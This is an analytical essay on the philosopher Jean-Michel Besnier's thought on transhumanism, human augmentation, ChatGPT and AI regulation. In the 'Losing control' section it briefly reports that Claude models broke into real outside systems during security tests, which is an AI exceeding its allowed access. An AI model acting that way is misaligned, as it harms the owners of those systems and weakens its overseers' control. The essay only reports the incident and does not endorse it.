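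Besnier writes that people should "certainly not" oppose assisted reproduction or go back to births without ultrasound. He wants to revive a concern for vulnerability, which he associates with empathy, desire and communication, in societies that have put living longer ahead of living well. The essay leaves open how to do this while continuing to offer these medical services.

### Gnosticism: descent or likeness?

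The essay also compares transhumanism with Gnosticism, a group of early religious movements, many of them Christian, that saw the created world and the body as botched work to be escaped through knowledge. Deprez attributes the same comparison to Besnier's earlier *Demain les posthumains*. In 2019 Besnier calls it a "hypothesis of reading" and presents transhumanist prophecies as successors to these traditions. He names three precursors: Raymond Ruyer's *La Gnose de Princeton*, the magazine *Planète* and, indirectly, Jonas's work on Gnostic religion.

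To show that transhumanism descends from Gnosticism, one would need evidence that Gnostic ideas reached transhumanists, for example through texts they read or groups that passed the ideas on. The three precursors do not provide this evidence, because they are modern writers who saw something Gnostic in the culture of their own time and so anticipated Besnier's comparison. A shared dislike of finitude is weak evidence of descent from the Gnostics in particular, because Besnier finds the same wish to overcome the body in Plato, Fichte and Hegel.

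The comparison with the Gnostics fits transhumanists who hope to copy the mind onto a computer and leave the body behind. It fits those researching the diseases of old age much less well, because they want the body to last. The Gnostics also blamed the world on a clumsy or malicious craftsman, the demiurge, and did not propose to do his work themselves. When Besnier writes that assisted reproduction has a "demiurgic" spirit, he compares the engineers to the demiurge rather than to the Gnostics.

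Deprez contrasts readings like Besnier's with the "deflationary" approach of Hottois, who studies transhumanism for its own ideas and not as a symptom of something else. Hottois treats it as one more materialist and pragmatic philosophy of technology. Its aim is "amortality", which means not dying of illness or old age, though accidents could still kill. But Deprez also challenges Hottois, asking how the prediction of an immortal "human 2.0" for 2045 by Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist who works for Google, differs from religious prophecy. Some transhumanists therefore do have the religious tone that Besnier hears, even if their descent from Gnosticism is doubtful.

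### Heirs of the Enlightenment?

In 2019 Besnier wrote that transhumanism descends from modernity's ideals as much as from the Gnostics, because it refuses to let fate or nature dictate human life. But he added that modern thinkers such as Condorcet saw humanity as continuous with nature, while transhumanists want a break, which they call the Singularity. By 2023 he no longer accepted the link to modernity, and told an audience that transhumanists "are not heirs of the century of the Enlightenment". He called the opposite view fallacious because progress is continuous, whereas a mutation is a rupture.

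The two statements can be reconciled if transhumanists inherited the aim of autonomy but gave up the gradual way of reaching it. In that case, the flat denial of 2023 goes too far. Condorcet is also a poor example to support it. In his sketch of human progress, written shortly before his death in 1794, he imagined that medicine would lengthen life without any assignable limit, until people died only from accidents or from slowly wearing out. This is close to what Hottois calls amortality. Heirs of the Enlightenment were also not always attached to continuity. The French revolutionaries, for example, restarted the calendar.

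Other writers accept that transhumanism is an heir to the Enlightenment, though not always approvingly. Jacq (2023) describes extropianism, an early Californian form of transhumanism, as a philosophy that invokes reason and progress in continuity with the Enlightenment. In *Humanisme post et trans*, Herbrechter (2025) argues that transhumanists treat technology as a means of keeping the liberal promise of autonomy and tend to ignore postmodern criticism of the autonomous self.

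French transhumanists object to the idea of rupture. In the texts listed in *Echange avec Jean-Michel Besnier*, they argue with him over whether living for 1,000 years is desirable. Roux does not name Besnier but complains that French-language critics still describe the movement as it was at its origin. He says American transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean only a greatly improved human, whereas the critics take the word to mean something that comes after humanity and must therefore be inhuman. His association calls its programme an extension of humanism. It doubts that uploading would preserve the same person and regards the Singularity as closer to spiritual prophecy than to science.

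Roux also cites internal surveys of the roughly 2,000 members of the international association, in which about 20 per cent were libertarians and more than 40 per cent preferred a left-leaning version concerned with equality and risk. These figures count against Besnier's 2023 claim that transhumanists are generally libertarians with no use for the state. But Roux has an interest in presenting the movement as moderate, and his French association had only a little over a hundred members in 2017. He also concedes that the libertarians went on to run the large technology companies and that they are mostly the ones who "make real transhumanism".

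## Statements on AI and present standing, since 2019

Besnier signed the May 2019 essay on birth as professor emeritus, so he had retired from the Sorbonne chair by then. He still directed the CNRS cluster on connected health. He contributed to an encyclopaedic dictionary of identity that the philosopher Jean Gayon edited for Gallimard (2020), and published a short book on sport in October 2021.

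In *Le Sport, trop vite, trop haut, trop fort* (2021), Besnier turns the Olympic motto into a question ("too fast, too high, too strong?") and asks whether people have any obsession left except running 100 metres in three seconds. He suggests that crowds might accept their own imperfection before they start cheering for exoskeletons. He suspects that the wish to perfect the body gradually becomes a wish to be rid of it, because the body resists being perfected.

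The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who directs the think tank Institut Diderot, also credits Besnier as co-author of *L'humain augmenté* (Éditions de l'Aube, 2022). Little else about this book is on record, and readers can easily confuse it with Kleinpeter's CNRS volume of the same title (2013), which includes articles from *Hermès*. Besnier and Liogier's *Entre Bioéthique et Transhumanisme* (2024) appeared in the review *France Forum*. Its abstract proposes that people who want to restrain biotechnology and people who want to transcend the human condition both wish to recover the "taste for life". Besnier was harsher on transhumanists in the 2023 lecture, where he said that they hope for the end of the human. The softer tone may come from Liogier, whose concepts the article uses.

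Besnier seems to have made no public statement on AI in 2025 or 2026, so the main sources for his recent views are the discussion after the 2023 lecture and a newspaper article from May 2024.

### Repaired or augmented

Michel Hannoun, a doctor and former member of parliament, told Besnier after the lecture that he had glasses, stents, implants and an artificial hip. He said he already felt like an augmented man but was not a transhumanist. Besnier replied that Hannoun was a repaired man, because the devices had restored capacities that are normal for the species. An augmented human would gain a capacity that the species does not have, such as a shark's sensitivity to electric fields or a bat's echolocation, if gene editing ever made these possible. Besnier also counted drugs that would let someone go without sleep for days as augmentation. He thought a pacemaker might just qualify, because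 it works by itself inside the body, but then pointed out that it only maintains an existing mechanism.

This is a good answer to the common remark that anyone who wears glasses is already augmented, because correcting people's eyesight implies nothing about shark genes. But the answer depends on the "norms of the species", and these are less clear than Besnier needs. Poor near vision is normal in people over fifty, and reading glasses restore the sight of a younger person. If that counts as repair, so does a treatment that gives an eighty-year-old the arteries of a thirty-year-old. Enough treatments of this kind would lead to the very long lives that transhumanists want, without adding any new faculty. The drug against sleep raises the opposite difficulty, since everybody can already stay awake and the drug would only let them do so for longer. Sports officials faced a real case in 2008,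 when they had to decide whether the sprinter Oscar Pistorius's carbon-fibre blades merely restored his ability to run.

Besnier also has reservations about the word "repair". In the 2019 essay he rejected it for living human beings and preferred "care", because he opposes the mechanistic view of life as something with replaceable parts. In 2023 he observed that medicine increasingly speaks of repairing patients, and that people want to use a deficiency as an occasion to impose an augmentation. He concluded that "the augmented human" comes out of the repaired one. He therefore defends the distinction between repair and augmentation but expects it to disappear gradually in practice. Alexandre had predicted much the same in 2016, but did not see it as a reason to resist.

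Hannoun also raised a more political concern, that whoever manufactures the parts might one day decide which kinds of people to produce, and for which jobs. Besnier took this as a point about whether machines will always need engineers. He spoke about drones and did not address who would hold that power.

### Ariel Kyrou's objection

In the lecture, Besnier described two groups that want to end human dominance. He said transhumanists think humans are feeble and that their own technology will overtake them, while many ecologists think humans are harmful. He put Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers in the second group because they reject the sharp modern division between humans and the rest of nature and call for a politics that includes both.

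Ariel Kyrou, a journalist and essayist who writes about new technologies, called this a dangerous shortcut. He argued that ecological thinkers such as Stengers and Donna Haraway take the limits of a finite world seriously, whereas transhumanists want to abolish limits. He also said the two groups differ over the body. Transhumanists want to merge with human-made machines, so in his view they never really leave the human world. The ecologists want to return to the body and to matter, including animals, plants and minerals. They denounce Promethean pride and do not share the shame about being born that Besnier had described.

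Besnier agreed that ecologists should not be confused with transhumanists, and that ecologists value the body in a way transhumanists do not. But he maintained that both want to be done with the human being as we have known it. He gave extropianism as an example of their kinship. Its founder, Max More, wanted technology to resist entropy, the tendency towards disorder that would eventually extinguish the world. Besnier linked this to schemes against global warming, such as deflecting sunlight with small mirrors or even moving the Earth further from the Sun. Kyrou answered that many of the people he had named oppose geoengineering.

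Kyrou made the stronger argument. The extropian example shows some transhumanists applying their usual methods to an environmental problem, which is no evidence that Latour or Stengers shares their aims. Wanting humans to stop treating themselves as separate from nature is also different from wanting them to disappear. Comte-Sponville tried to defend the comparison by saying that most people on both sides share an antihumanism. He cited a book by Yves Paccalet with a title that amounts to "good riddance" to humanity. The label fits Paccalet, but a politics that gives non-humans a voice still includes humans.

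The grouping is also odd because Kyrou's ecologists are among Besnier's more obvious allies, at least on the question of limits. Besnier ended the lecture by saying that anyone who rejects posthumanism must accept a finite idea of the human and rehabilitate vulnerability.

### Sign, signal and ChatGPT

Claude Habib, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne-Nouvelle, noticed that, in Besnier's account, mystery had strangely moved from people to machines. Engineers accept that they do not know what happens inside an algorithm, yet they reduce people to stimulus and response and deny them any inner life. Besnier answered with the term "desymbolisation", which he had used without explanation at the end of the 2019 essay. He means the loss of language, inner life and shared symbols in a culture built on automatic reactions.

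The lecture had given two extreme examples. In *Walden Two* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a small society organised by conditioning its members' behaviour. Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist who experiments with implanted chips, hopes to replace language with direct communication between brains, because he thinks words cause disagreement and make lying possible. Besnier thinks that ordinary digital culture has a similar tendency, because it constantly prompts people to react. For him, intelligence includes the ability to resist an automatic response. People also show it when they do things that serve no purpose, such as writing poetry, an idea close to Bataille's expenditure without use.

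Besnier extends this argument to AI by distinguishing signs from signals. A sign invites its receiver to answer with other signs, which opens a dialogue, while a signal calls for a behaviour. His example of a signal is a red light, at which drivers stop without negotiating. He holds that conversational programs appear to use signs but produce only signals. He says ChatGPT has stored enormous numbers of words and sentences and calculates which word is likely to follow another. In his account, one word triggers the next, much as the light triggers braking, and the resulting chain gives an impression of sense.

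Comte-Sponville agreed with much of what Besnier had said but was not satisfied. When the magazine *Challenges* asked him for an article on ChatGPT, he had asked ChatGPT to write it. The result was flat but not stupid, and he thought the editors would merely have found him uninspired. He then gave the program his wife's age and tastes and asked for a love poem, which was no masterpiece but perfectly coherent. These results troubled him because he believed that ChatGPT, having no consciousness, cannot read or write, and yet it does the work.

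Besnier's reply explains how the machine produces its text but leaves the puzzle largely unsolved. If a calculation about words can write a passable article, either writing one requires less dialogue and inner life than he supposed, or the calculation captures more of what words mean than the comparison with a red light suggests. He did allow that ChatGPT might be a way to test whether the opposition he had drawn holds, a more cautious position than his flat claim earlier in the discussion.

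Besnier's definition causes trouble here because it distinguishes signs from signals by what they call for in the person who receives them. A chatbot's message very often leads the user to reply, object or ask for something else, so by this standard it is a sign. To call it a signal, Besnier has to consider the machine, where one word triggers another, instead of the reader. A better definition would require the sender of a sign to mean something by it. That would exclude ChatGPT if it means nothing, but the argument would then be about intention or consciousness, which word statistics alone cannot settle. His account of the statistics has also become incomplete. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on people's judgements and on problems with checkable answers. The model still produces text piece by piece from probabilities, but these no longer simply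 reflect which word usually follows which.

AI has since done much harder work than a magazine article. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Nobody had found the answer before, so the model could not have copied it. If "only signals" means that such a machine can only rearrange familiar phrases into something plausible, this result refutes that claim.

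The disproof does not show that the model understood the problem as a mathematician does, or that it had anything to say to anyone. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without asking what its author experienced, so a correct proof is poor evidence for or against experience. Besnier could therefore still claim that no one is speaking when the machine produces text, but he would have to stop using that claim to predict what the machine cannot do. His remark about useless activity needs the same adjustment, because a problem in pure geometry has about as little immediate use as a poem. Producing such things does not separate people from machines, although wanting to produce them for their own sake still might.

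### The article in *La Croix*

On 14 May 2024 the Catholic daily *La Croix* published on its website *Intelligence artificielle*, an article by Besnier, the mathematician Philippe Besse and the journalist Juliette Duquesne. The article argues that the first danger of AI is that people become machines by constantly dealing with machines. Shops and public services make their customers talk to computers, and people impoverish their language to suit the interface. Besnier had made this argument about telephone menus in 2012, but it is harder to sustain for systems that accept ordinary sentences. The stronger version of the argument is that a system relying on the most frequent statistical relations neglects whatever is unusual about a person, and that its users may slowly conform to its predictions.

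The more technical passages probably draw on Besse's field. To build an AI system, developers collect partial data about the past, sort, clean and label them, then train an algorithm on the strongest correlations. The three writers say that each step simplifies reality and that the finished system still cannot explain its decisions. They consider such systems unreliable at predicting human behaviour, and warn of errors and discrimination when institutions use them for health care, jobs, education, justice or credit.

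The evidence about London taxi drivers is weaker than Besnier and colleagues suggest. They report that drivers who use maps have a more developed hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, than drivers who use GPS. But the well-known study of these drivers, which Eleanor Maguire and colleagues published in 2000, compared them with people who did not drive taxis. The three papers the article cites examine navigation in other groups. They give some reason to think that following instructions exercises the brain less than planning a route, but they do not establish that GPS makes part of the brain shrink.

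The article's main political complaint is that the EU's AI Act requires no conformity check before companies deploy these systems. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most uses in employment, education and credit, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the complaint is fair if it means that no independent check is required. The three also say that the Act ignores the environment. It does little on the subject, though it requires makers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption.

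Even so, this position was more practical than Besnier's a year earlier. Sophie Nerbonne of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, had asked him about the 1978 law that forbids computing from harming human identity. Besnier replied that every current development in technoscience harms that identity and that the CNIL's approach still needed some work, but he proposed no rule of his own. In *La Croix*, he and his co-authors ask for a political debate on the benefits and risks of an AI system before anyone deploys it.

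### Losing control

The three writers also complain that predictions about when machines will overtake humans distract people from less visible dangers. This part of the article has aged least well. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during security tests. These incidents fall far short of a takeover, but they make the loss of control a practical problem.

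Besnier had taken that fear more seriously in an undated interview with the DirectIndustry e-magazine. The interview probably took place between 2017, when the OECD published a report that seems to be the source of one figure it cites, and the arrival of ChatGPT, which neither speaker mentions. Asked what people fear about AI, Besnier says they fear losing control to a technology that now governs their behaviour and thoughts. When the interviewer suggests that this is exaggerated, he points to job losses and concludes that "the fantasy seems to me to be true".

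Several of the facts he gives in support are unreliable. He says that according to the OECD only 13 per cent of our activities will resist AI, so that 87 per cent can be automated. The likely source is the OECD's *Computers and the future of skill demand*, where the 13 per cent are workers who use literacy, numeracy and computer problem-solving every day at a level clearly above that of computers. Because the figure is a share of workers and covers only three skills, subtracting it from 100 does not give the share of activities that can be automated. In a policy brief, the OECD (2018) estimated that about one job in seven might be lost to automation and that many others would change significantly. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but Besnier overstated what the OECD had found.

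He also cites an appeal by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky entitled "AI can kill the human race", but no open letter with that title seems to exist. He may have merged Hawking's 2014 warning to the BBC that AI could end the human race with a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, which Hawking, Musk and Chomsky signed. He wrongly blames robot traders for the 2008 financial crisis, which began with bad mortgage lending.

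Besnier makes a better argument about medicine in the interview. A traditional doctor looks for the cause of a patient's symptoms, whereas a newer kind of medicine compares data from the patient's sensors with data from large groups and bases the diagnosis on correlations. The doctor then depends on a machine and may no longer know why the diagnosis is right. In this sense, people lose control when a professional cannot check a machine's result, even if the machine does not rebel. Besnier connects this loss of control with "functional stupidity", a term from research on organisations for workplaces that encourage employees to react quickly and keep their knowledge to themselves.

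This makes the contrast with 2024 smaller than it first appears. Even in the interview, Besnier takes the supposed appeal as a warning that people might dehumanise themselves, and says that we are "simplifying ourselves". Asked whether the Singularity is likely, he talks about changing the human genome and gives no estimate. The main thing he had dropped by 2024 was his willingness to use the popular fear of machines to support his worry about dehumanisation, and because he had two co-authors, it is hard to know how far that was his decision.

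In 2023 Besnier mentioned that he sometimes works with researchers from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, on the augmented soldier. Seven or eight years earlier, he said, everyone there had assumed that a soldier controlled a drone remotely, but some drones now act on their own. Somebody still wrote the program that lets a drone decide whether to fire a missile, but he reported a growing sense of losing command, which had already left some soldiers "demoralised". He added that machines able to build other machines were not entirely implausible.

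### Is technology neutral?

In 2024 Besnier and his co-authors criticised society for believing that technology is neutral. In 2016 Alexandre and Besnier had declared, in a prologue they both signed, that technique is neither good nor bad in itself. The two statements are compatible up to a point. Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026) open their conversation in *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* with Melvin Kranzberg's maxim that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either. Kranzberg meant that the same device can have very different results in different settings, and often has effects that nobody intended. Someone who agrees with him can refuse to call AI evil and still expect it to change the people who use it.

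But the 2016 prologue also made everything depend on people's choices, the belief that Besnier criticised in 2024. He is unlikely to have changed his mind after ChatGPT, since *L'homme simplifié* was already at odds with the prologue, and in the DirectIndustry interview he claims that technology follows a logic of its own, so that AI would go on improving even if everyone agreed it was harmful. The prologue is the exception, perhaps because he wrote it with an opponent and they needed wording both could accept.

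Besnier's claim in the interview goes further than a denial of neutrality, and it is hard to reconcile with the demands in the *La Croix* article. If AI would improve regardless of what people decided, a debate about its benefits and risks could change very little. Later in the interview, Besnier says that technological progress needs language, politics and consultation to keep it in balance, which assumes that people can still influence it. The article's call for checks makes sense only on this second view.
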